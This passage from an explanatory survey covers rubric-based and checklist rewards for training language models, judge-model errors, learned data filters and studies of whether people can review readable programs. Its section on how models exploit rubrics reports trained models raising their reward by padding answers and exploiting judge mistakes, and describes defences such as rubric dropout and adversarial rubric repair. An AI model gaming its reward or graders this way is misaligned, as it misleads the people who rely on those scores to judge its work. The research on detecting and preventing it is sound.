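| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows explicit instructions, for example about format or content. Checklists did best on all three, leading by about five points on FollowBench, where both reward models made the original model worse. The other two benchmarks use ordinary requests and count how often a model's answer beats one from GPT-4. Skywork did best on both, beating the checklists by half a point on Arena-Hard and by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. After a correction for answer length, it still led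 on AlpacaEval by 41.5 to 37.1.

The paper's title is therefore an overstatement. The split probably arises because a checklist taken from a request covers what the user asked for, while human preferences also reflect qualities that users don't spell out. The judge's size doesn't explain the checklists' lead, since the model trained with the same judge but no checklist scored only 70.3 on FollowBench.

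The reward models also did better on most of RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer picks the answer that people prefer. On its safety questions, ArmoRM was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the checklists. A scorer can match people's preferences more often and still work less well for training, so such a test isn't enough on its own to choose between the two.

Checklists also take far more compute. Grading the answers took about four days on eight H100 GPUs, because the judge scored each item 25 times to average out its inconsistency. Scoring each item five times took 40 hours and kept much of the benefit.

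### The judge model is still opaque

Anyone can read a rubric criterion such as "says to call an ambulance at once", but a neural network decides whether an answer meets it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of several judge models with the majority verdict of three stronger models on the same answers and criteria.

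| Judge | Medical: agrees | Medical: wrongly credits | Science: agrees | Science: wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Replacing the judge changes the reward, even when nobody edits the rubric. At GPT-4o-mini's medical error rate, a judge applying a rubric with 14 criteria would give two or three doubtful verdicts per answer. A reviewer has to approve the rubric and the judge together, and repeat the review for each new version of the judge.

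Judges can give a reason for each verdict, and Autorubric requires one. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that these reasons are rationalisations after the fact, so a sensible reason doesn't prove that the judge used it. But a person can independently check the answer to a narrow question. A reviewer can look for the ambulance in the text and overrule the judge, but can't check a learned reward model's score of 1.3 in this way.

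The number of criteria is a bigger obstacle. Twenty thousand prompts with 7 to 20 criteria each add up to 140,000 to 400,000 criteria, and nobody will read most of them. In practice, a reviewer can inspect a sample of them and the instructions that the rubric-writing model received.

For some tasks, ordinary programs can replace most of a judge model's scoring. In RUBAS, every scorer but one is a fixed program that checks, for example, whether the agent called a required tool. The exception is a judge model, which decides only whether the agent refused a request. Loye and colleagues compared this reward with one from Qwen3Guard, a neural network that classifies outputs as safe or unsafe. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9% with the rubric and to 26.0% with Qwen3Guard, while the ability to use tools was about the same. On the larger Qwen3-14B,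 the gap was smaller, with risk scores of 24.8% for the rubric and 27.7% for Qwen3Guard. The rubric's advantage may come partly from its finer scale, since Qwen3Guard gave only a binary score.

Tool calls are easy to check with a program because they follow a fixed format, but such a program cannot decide whether a medical explanation is clear. Viswanathan and colleagues also used programs to check exact requirements, such as a minimum number of commas, and averaged the result with the judge's score. Adding these checks raised the FollowBench result from 73.8 to 75.3 for a model that had already learned to follow instructions, but lowered it from 55.3 to 51.7 for one that had not.

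### Adding a learned network to the scoring

The weighted sum is the one step that is completely readable, and recent work replaces it too. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, start from the weakness in the stroke example, that different sets of verdicts can have the same total. They borrow a method from educational testing, which treats each criterion like an exam question. An answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

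$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j\,(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A neural network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, under the assumption that quality follows a bell curve around zero.

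When used to train Qwen3.5-4B, this reward raised the share of criteria met from 73.4% to 75.1%, averaged over four datasets. Most of the gain came from the network. When the researchers instead took the difficulties from measured pass rates and set every $a_j$ to 1, the result was about level with the plain weighted sum. But POW3R, a readable rule that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ, achieved about half of the gain, reaching 74.3%.

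The gain did not carry over to two other models. The learned scoring was 0.2 points worse than the weighted sum on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, so even the 1.7-point gain could partly be luck. A clearer benefit is that the method can choose which criteria to judge. With half the criteria, it stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum that used all of them.

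The new reward gives a reviewer an extra network to check, and it also ignores the weights in the rubric. Suppose the network gives the ambulance criterion a difficulty of $b = -1.5$ (easy), the stroke and aspirin criteria $-1$ each (fairly easy), the explanation 0 (average) and the time of onset 1 (hard), with $a = 1$ for all five. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, answer A gets a reward of about 0.24 and answer B about −0.12. This breaks the tie, but training would now favour answer A, which doesn't mention an ambulance. Other values of $a$ and $b$ could reverse this, but the rubric's author has no direct control over them.

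### How models exploit rubrics

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge so that they could tell when a model started to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges without planted biases and distinguished reward hacking caused by the judge's mistakes from reward hacking caused by gaps in the rubric.

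To measure the first, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

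The researchers sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the required one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but its errors were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. A reviewer can address the first group by splitting any criterion that contains an "and".

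A better judge doesn't fix gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model's answers with those of the model after medical training with the stronger judge. The panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but favoured the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy and 2.91 lower for concision.

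The wording of the criteria is a plausible explanation. In a sample of 500 rubrics, about 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and under 9% was on criteria about correctness or things to avoid, so the easiest way to score higher is to add material. The evidence is only a correlation, and the panel consists of language models with faults of their own, but anyone can count the two kinds of criteria before training begins.

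These results also weaken some of the evidence for rubrics. HealthBench puts 76% of its weight on criteria that require something to be present, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same conflict between rubric scores and overall judgements on HealthBench. The HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues report may therefore come partly from answers that are longer but no better. Their gain on multiple-choice questions is smaller but more trustworthy.

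### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add a criterion. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, some models wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The team then added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly without off-topic material and suit the context in tone. This item combines two requirements, and judges most often give credit wrongly on items of that kind. Judges can also be poor at enforcing brevity. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the chatbot replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

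*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but ignores a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always works. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, dropping each with probability one half removes the requirement only one time in eight. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which helped further.

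GPT-4o-mini served as the judge during training, and a stronger model checked the results on other benchmarks. With the full rubric, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked and then fell, while its score from the training judge on the same benchmark kept rising. The table shows the stronger judge's scores.

| | Best point of the run | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
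| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have helped more, especially in science, where it would have saved 17 points. That point is hard to find because the stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They have the model write answers after seeing the rubric, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In all their main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of when the panel rated the model highest. Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R as a remedy, but it did worse than the unmodified rubric.

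### Searching for better rubrics

People or language models write rubrics, and none of the rubrics above came from a program search like the one that found Lion. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by repeatedly attacking and repairing a rubric. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but does the task badly. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

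In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion for the location. Across nine test sets, rubrics from a single prompt gave the better of two answers the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Models trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons.

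This loop edits readable text and keeps the edits that pass a test, much as the Lion search did. But it works on one rubric at a time rather than a population, and it doesn't test candidates in training runs. Language models alone decide which edits to keep, so a defect that all of them miss will stay in the rubric.

Scoring each candidate by training a model would be hard when every prompt has its own rubric, because one rubric among 20,000 affects the finished model too little for a training run to show whether an edit helped. A search could more easily work on parts that all the rubrics share, such as the four category weights or the instructions for writing criteria. Shan and Shao describe systems that update their criteria during training in response to the model's latest answers. They warn that the rubric and model can then drift together, and a reviewer who approved the first version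 would have to keep checking later ones.

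## Explicit rules in place of learned data filters

A filter determines which documents a model can learn from, and on web data it discards far more than it keeps. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the company Essential AI built starting with 248.4 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Step | Share removed at this step | Documents left |
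|---|---|---|
| Exact copies within one crawl | 32.1% | 168.7 billion |
| Exact copies across crawls | 45.6% | 91.7 billion |
| Near copies | 23.1% | 70.5 billion |
| Pages not in English | 50.8% | 34.8 billion |
| Low-quality pages | 32.1% | 23.6 billion |

Most of the removed text is duplicate, and a reviewer can check whether two pages are copies. The last step removes fewer documents (11.2 billion), but it is the hardest to review because it depends on what the developers mean by quality.

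### Hand-written rules and small classifiers

Hojel and colleagues wrote the rules for that last step by hand and tuned the thresholds themselves. Slightly shortened, they are

```
drop if words < 50
drop if a few phrases or repeated passages fill too much of the page
keep if math_score > 0.3 or code_score > 0.3
drop if share_of_unique_words > 0.95
drop if share_of_words_without_letters > 0.6
drop if obscene_words > 10
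drop if english_score < 0.6
```

The first line that applies decides whether a page is kept. A reader can spot two oddities without running the filter. The limit on obscene words is the same regardless of length, so a 60-word comment with ten of them passes that line while a whole novel with eleven fails. Also, any page with a high enough mathematics score skips the obscenity check. However, the scores for mathematics, code and English come from trained classifiers, so even this list is not fully readable.

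Until about 2024, most large public datasets relied on rules of this kind. Developers then began to run a classifier on the pages the rules kept. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model graded the educational value of sample pages, and a smaller classifier learned to imitate the grades. For DCLM-baseline, developers trained a small text classifier to recognise writing that resembles instructions and explanations, and kept the top 10% of pages. These classifiers learn to imitate labels or examples, and their training never measures whether the pages they select produce a better language model.

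### DataRater and the meta-learned filter

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, made that measurement the objective. Their filter, built at Google DeepMind, is a network with 50 million weights that gives each document $i$ a score $s_i$. During outer training, the scores decide how much each document in a batch contributes to the gradient:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

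In a batch of three documents with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An inner model takes two training steps with these weights, and the researchers measure its loss on held-out text from the same dataset. They then use calculus to trace that loss back through both steps and adjust the scoring network to reduce the loss. Tracing through as many as eight steps made little difference. The measurements came from eight inner models with 400 million parameters each.

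After outer training, the network discards the lowest-scoring documents in each batch. The best share to discard was smaller for cleaner data, falling from 75% for the Pile, a largely unfiltered collection, to 50% for a lightly filtered version of the web dataset C4 and 10% for the standard version. To fill a batch of 128 documents from the Pile, the system has to score 512. Because the cutoff is relative to each batch, a document can be kept in one batch and discarded in another, so a reviewer has no fixed standard to hold it to.

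Across three datasets, four model sizes and seven measures, filtering improved 73 of 84 results. For models with one billion weights, it cut the compute needed to match an unfiltered run by up to 46.6%, including the compute used for scoring. Outer training took about 58.4% of the compute of one such run, so at the highest rate of saving, the total savings exceed that amount during the second run. Standard C4 left little room for improvement, and the loss on Wikipedia text rose slightly, from 2.95 to 2.97.

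Calian and colleagues can describe what their network scores low only by showing examples and plotting scores for different parts of the Pile. The low-scoring documents include garbled encodings, scanning errors, long runs of whitespace, tables of numbers, private security keys, English in capital letters and text in other languages. Several of these suggest sensible rules, such as a limit on the share of capitals. But the examples don't show where the network's cutoffs are, or what else it discards.

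The low scores for other languages probably come from the objective, since the network learned to help a model predict the Pile, which is over 97% English. When the researchers instead used conversations selected by people as the held-out text, the network gave forums and podcasts much more weight. So the held-out text is the part of the design that a reviewer can read, and it largely determines the rest. Calian and colleagues warn that if this text underrepresents some groups, the filter may learn to discard text relevant to them. They recommend auditing both the objective and the filtered data before release.

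### Distilling a filter into rules

A rule-distilled filter would replace such a network with a short list of conditions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the documents that the learned filter will see, and record which ones it keeps.
2. Choose features that a person can check, such as length, subject, type of page or the share of repeated lines.
3. Fit a short rule list or a small decision tree to the recorded decisions, with a limit on the number of conditions.
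4. Measure fidelity on documents that played no part in the fitting.
5. Train one model on the filter's selection and another on the rules' selection, with the same amount of text, and compare them.

Only the last step needs training runs. A third model trained on a random selection is a useful comparison, since the other two may perform alike simply because the choice of data has little effect.

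Fidelity needs to be measured carefully when a filter rejects most documents. For example, a classifier might keep 200 of 1,000 documents and the rules might keep 210, with 170 in both selections.

| | Rules keep | Rules drop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier keeps** | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| **Classifier drops** | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| **Total** | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

The rules and the classifier agree on 170 + 760 = 930 documents, a fidelity of 93%. Yet the classifier drops 40 of the 210 documents that the rules keep (19%), and the rules drop 15% of the documents that the classifier keeps. A rule that drops everything would have a fidelity of 80% here, and 90% for a classifier that keeps only the top 10%, like the one behind DCLM-baseline.

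One correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Hojel and colleagues use a variant of it to compare document labels. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

By chance, both would keep a document 0.2 × 0.21 = 4.2% of the time and both would drop it 0.8 × 0.79 = 63.2% of the time. Chance agreement $P_e$ is therefore 0.674, and kappa is 0.79, compared with zero for the rule that drops everything.

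Kappa can also mislead, because it becomes very sensitive when one answer dominates. In one of Hojel and colleagues' comparisons, agreement on the education level of pages rose from 96% to 98%, while kappa fell from 0.88 to 0.79. Publishing the four counts in the table is safer, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

The counts still don't show which documents the two selections disagree on. If the 40 extra documents are borderline cases, they may do no harm. If they are all shop pages, or if the 30 missing ones are all about chemistry, the finished model could differ in ways that the 93% fidelity doesn't reflect. Document length also matters, because if the extra documents are twice as long as the others, they make up 32% of the training text instead of 19%. A reviewer should therefore ask for the counts by subject and source, and in words as well as documents.

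### Readable queries over a model's labels

Essential-Web comes close to a rule-distilled filter, but a network supplies the features. A language model with half a billion weights labels every document in twelve categories, including subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. Anyone can then select documents with a short query. The one for mathematics amounts to

```
keep if subject = mathematics
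    and page_type is on the allowed lists
    and reasoning is at least basic
    and correctness is high or exceptional
```

It selects 19.8 million of the 23.6 billion documents. Labelling the whole dataset took about 90,000 GPU-hours, but a new query needs no further labelling.

Hojel and colleagues tested their selections by continuing to train 2.3-billion-weight models on each dataset for 80 billion tokens. For each field, they built one selection from labels alone and another from labels plus the score of an existing quality classifier. The table shows the average of the published test results for each field, in per cent.

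| Field | Best competing dataset | Labels only | Labels and classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Code | 35.2 | 34.3 | 40.2 |
| Medicine | 37.2 | 37.0 | 40.4 |
| Science and engineering | 27.7 | 29.1 | 34.5 |

The paper's abstract attributes its results to "nothing more than SQL-style filters" and reports that they are 8.0% worse than the best alternative in mathematics, 14.3% better in code, 8.6% better in medicine and 24.5% better in science and engineering. All four figures come from the right-hand column, where the query includes a threshold on an opaque score. With labels alone, the selections are about 11% worse in mathematics, 2% worse in code, level in medicine and 5% better in science and engineering. The lead in science and engineering is only 1.4 points, on a test where each score has a standard error of 0.8 and guessing gets about 25%.

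In medicine and in science and engineering, the two selections differ only in the classifier threshold, so the gaps of 3.5 and 5.4 points are a fair estimate of what a developer loses by using these particular queries without the opaque score. The gap in code is harder to interpret because the second query also drops the correctness requirement and adds pages about mathematics.

As with a rubric's judge model, a network decides which pages meet these conditions, and some of its labels are more trustworthy than others. The mathematics label selected 97.6% of the pages on a set of human-vetted mathematical sites but only 0.52% of all pages. For leftover web-page code, the labelling model's kappa with two stronger language models was only 0.27. Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Six annotators labelled samples of pages for subject, type, reasoning and education level, and their average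 kappa with one another ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, lower than each person's agreement with the language models.

Essential-Web would be convenient for attempting a full distillation. It stores the DCLM classifier's score next to the twelve labels, so a developer could fit rules to the score without running either model. The results in medicine and science suggest that this would be difficult, because the score adds information that the hand-written queries miss. Rules fitted to the score might recover part of that information.

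### A cleaning program for every document

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Every Example*, took a different approach. Their system, ProX, uses a small language model to write a separate program for each document. The model first decides whether to keep the document, and then edits what remains. For a lecturer's page on a university website, part of the output was

```
keep_doc()
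remove_lines(line_start=0, line_end=5)
normalize(source_str="Pages: 1 3 4", target_str="")
```

The last line deletes leftover page numbers. To teach the small model this task, Zhou and colleagues had Llama 3, a much larger model from Meta, write the decisions and programs for sample documents.

They then trained language models with about 750 million weights on 26 billion tokens from each version of a web dataset and averaged the scores on ten tests.

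| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before further filtering | 42.1 |
| Best of three sets of hand-written rules | 42.8 |
| All three sets together | 42.3 |
| ProX, keeping or dropping whole documents | 43.5 |
| ProX, with edits inside documents | 44.6 |

Just over half of ProX's gain comes from choosing documents. The rest comes from edits within documents, which a keep-or-drop filter cannot make, so a version of ProX distilled into explicit rules would also need rules for editing lines and phrases. Hand-written rules did even worse on a collection of mathematical pages. A model with 1.1 billion weights averaged 21.5 on mathematics tests after training on the original pages, 18.4 after rule-based filtering and 25.7 after ProX. Rules that suit ordinary web pages can evidently remove useful mathematics.

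Even with the smallest version of ProX, cleaning the data for the 750-million-weight model would take as much compute as training that model on another 12 billion tokens. The trade-off improves for larger models. At 1.7 billion weights, training on cleaned data matched the result of ordinary training with 58% of the compute, including the cleaning but not the initial training of the cleaning model.

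Individual programs are easy to check for mistakes. Another line of the program for the lecturer's page deletes a web address only up to the word "user", leaving the meaningless identifier that follows. Zhou and colleagues report failures in under 0.5% of programs, but the failures they describe are repeated or empty output and attempts to remove text that isn't there. A program that runs but leaves stray text behind may not count as a failure.

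As a filter, though, ProX is hardly easier to review than a classifier. For a page about the journalist Michael Lewis, the whole program is `drop_doc()`, which gives no criterion that a reader could dispute. The general policy for dropping pages is still inside the network, and nobody can read a program for every page on the web. A reviewer can, however, limit the available functions. `remove_lines` can only delete text, but `normalize` can insert any string. Requiring its replacement text to be empty would guarantee that the cleaning model never adds words to the training data, but it would also block some legitimate corrections.

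### What inspection of filters has revealed

Readable labels can help people examine an opaque filter even if they don't replace it. Hojel and colleagues ran their labelling model on FineMath 3+, a dataset that a mathematics classifier had selected, and found that only 61.9% of its documents were labelled as mathematics. Many of the others were about physics or economics. Including them isn't necessarily a fault, because FineMath 3+ produced the best mathematics results in the study's comparison. A developer who replaced the classifier with the rule "keep mathematics" would discard more than a third of the selection.

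A more troubling result comes from *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), which rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description. The rebuilt filter is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word or short phrase and turns the total into a probability. It was trained to separate books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages, and was 91.7% accurate. The study then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, were more likely to be rated high quality.

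The scores also did not match other measures of quality, including the factual reliability of news sources and literary awards. The newspapers are not a random sample, since all the schools used the same website template, and the data describe neighbourhoods rather than individual writers. Still, a filter that ranks student writing partly by the school's location would be hard to defend as neutral data cleaning.

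To see which features raise or lower the filter's scores, Gururangan and colleagues fitted a second regression to its scores on 10,000 opinion pieces. An article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5.

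A short rule list would have exposed some of this sooner, because anyone who read "prefer long articles" or "avoid the first person" could have objected before the filter ran. The original filter was a simple formula, but its very large number of weights made it hard to read. The rebuilt version stores each weight under a number computed from the phrase, not under the phrase itself, so nobody can read down the table and notice that personal writing scores low.

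The link with wealth is different because it would not have appeared in any rule. Finding it required matching articles to census data, and a filter made of ten plain rules would need the same test. But there was an earlier warning that was visible without access to the weights, because OpenAI had disclosed which kinds of text served as examples of quality. Gururangan and colleagues show that some of these sources are narrow. In a public replica of the web-article collection, 1% of the sites supply 75% of the documents.

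Distilling the filter into rules could even hide its social bias. Topic, pronouns and length account for only about a third of the variation in the filter's scores on opinion pieces, so rules built from them would imitate it poorly. The rules might drop the bias, keep it or add a new one, and auditing them would not show what the original filter had done. Developers who distil a filter should therefore run the newspaper test on both the filter and the rules, and publish the share of articles that each keeps from richer and poorer areas.

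## What people can establish by reading a program

The case for readable components assumes that reading one helps people predict its behaviour and catch its faults. Developers often leave this assumption untested. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), for example, presents a search for short scheduling programs, describes them as more interpretable than neural networks, and leaves studies with people to future work. Other researchers have run such studies, and the results depend heavily on what they asked people to do.

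### Three levels of understanding

Someone who reads a program may be able to say what it computes, predict its output for a new input, or predict its effect on a trained model. This table gives a question about Lion for each of these.

| What the reader can do | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the code computes | What does `m = interp(g, m, 0.99)` do? | It updates a running average, in which the new gradient counts for 1% |
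| Predict the output for a new input | A weight of 0.3 has a stored average of 0.001 and a gradient of −0.02. Where does it go, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and $\lambda = 1$? | Up, to 0.30007 |
| Predict the effect on a trained model | Will a language model with a billion weights end with a lower loss than under AdamW? | Only training runs can answer this |

The weight goes up because $0.9 \times 0.001 - 0.1 \times 0.02$ is negative, and Lion moves weights against the sign of that mix. Working this out takes about ten arithmetic operations. A run of 100,000 steps on a billion weights takes about $10^{15}$, and each new gradient depends on all the weights and on the next batch of data, so nobody can follow a whole run by reading the program.

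People can use algebra to establish some of a program's effects on the finished model, such as the limit of $1/\lambda$ that Lion places on the size of each weight. They can't use it to establish that the model will be good, and some effects show up only when the program is tested on outside data, as in the audit of GPT-3's filter with school newspapers.

### Predicting what a rule list will do

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how well people can use written rules. They recruited 900 people online and showed them lists of rules for which foods or medicines suited fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given one was correct, or decided whether changing one input would change that answer. In the experiments on length, the lists had 2,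 5 or 10 lines.

Each extra line added about one second to the time people needed to answer, and each newly defined concept added about six. Length had no significant effect on accuracy, but the type of question did. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about 80% lower for "what if" questions than for plain predictions. This matters for training components because reviewers mostly ask "what if" questions, such as what happens when a gradient is zero or one batch is corrupted.

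The accuracy result looks better than it should because Lage and colleagues analysed only 367 of the 900 participants. They excluded the others mainly for failing the practice questions, which removed the people who struggled most with the rules. They had also told participants to put accuracy before speed.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run models by hand and answer "what if" questions about them, and did find that accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. The two results are compatible, because a reader can skip to the line that applies in a rule list but has to follow every line of an optimizer like Lion, which executes them all at every step. The number of operations is therefore probably the better guide to difficulty for optimizers.

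Lage and colleagues also found that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out a concept in place than when it used a name defined on a separate line. If this carries over to code, splitting a formula into many small named steps could make it slower to check, even though each line becomes simpler. The program Lion came from is an extreme case, with intermediate variables called `v845` and `v968`.

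### Noticing that a readable model is wrong

People who can predict a model's output may still not notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a formula that added up a fixed amount for each feature. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the formula used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

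People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The main test of error detection was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for this apartment was far too high. People who could see the formula could have spotted the problem, but in three of the four experiments they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see it.

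| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to the US median | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Smaller corrections |
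| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, because the disadvantage disappeared when a message drew attention to the unusual rooms.

This is good evidence that displaying a formula is not enough for people to catch its mistakes. It is weaker evidence about expert review, because the participants were laypeople pricing one apartment at a time, with no reason to examine the formula. The researchers, who read it as a reviewer would, saw the large amount per bathroom, realised it would give absurd prices for some apartments, and designed the test case accordingly. They point out that this would have been harder with an opaque model.

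A reviewer can check an optimizer the same way, by looking for a suspicious term and then constructing an input that exposes it. The long run of zero gradients in the earlier example is such an input, and it showed that Adam's published step limit was wrong.

### Short programs that experts could not explain

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examines programs from FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes candidate programs and an evolutionary search keeps the best ones. The programs choose a bin for each item as it arrives, and the goal is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule, BestFit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

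The program c12 is a chain of conditions on the space that would be left in a bin. Herrmann and Pallez could explain it by reading it. It puts the item in a bin where at most 7 units of space would be left, or, if there is none, in one where more than 21 would be left. Ten of its lines never affect a decision, because an empty bin is always available and always scores higher than the bins those lines describe.

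Another program, c14, is a short piece of arithmetic that the researchers could not fully understand by reading. They could follow it as far as the fourth line, which subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. To find out what this does, they compared the program's choices on 50,000 items with those of a rule that always picks the emptiest bin. c14 usually opens a new bin unless an existing one fits the item exactly or would have more than about 20 units left, a threshold that does not appear in the code.

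Anyone can calculate the score that c14 gives a particular bin, so the only difficulty is predicting the combined effect of thousands of bin choices. Herrmann and Pallez conclude that a reader could not have predicted from the code that c14 would beat BestFit. They add that their analysis was no different from what a black box would have required. The second claim is slightly too strong, because their reading of the fourth line suggested comparing c14 with the emptiest-bin rule, although they still had to run the experiment.

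Once the two specialists understood the behaviour, they wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable thresholds. On the type of data for which the search had produced c14, this rule did 0.12% better than c14 and 3.39% better than BestFit. They acknowledge that knowing a better rule than BestFit existed may have helped them find one. The study also relies on their own analysis rather than a trial with a sample of readers, but it is the closest of these studies to the task of reviewing a machine-found optimizer.

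### Finding faults in machine-written code

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course. The students asked a language model for code, and when the code was correct, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small fault. Across 2,636 sessions, students were more likely to edit the code directly when the fault was planted than when the error came from their own instructions, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. But the course had warned them to expect mistakes, and they saw which tests failed. The study shows that people can repair a small fault once a test has revealed it, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed the fault by reading the code.

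*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tests how well language models, rather than people, find faults in code without failing tests to guide them. Claude found all five textbook faults, such as a page count that was off by one, in every run. When spotting the fault required knowing the conventions of a specialist field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. For one function that estimates a rate between two known values, the reviewing model marked the faulty method as correct in all five runs and flagged something else instead. Each experiment had only five functions, so the rates are rough.

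People can miss a harmful effect even in readable code, because they can see what each line does but may not know what it should do. A written requirement, such as a limit on the size of each weight, specifies part of what the code should do.

### When there is too much code to read

AI can now write code changes faster than people can review them (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*). The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. It covered 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

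| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share accepted | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They describe the acceptance rate as "essentially flat", although the share not accepted rose from 9% to 15%.

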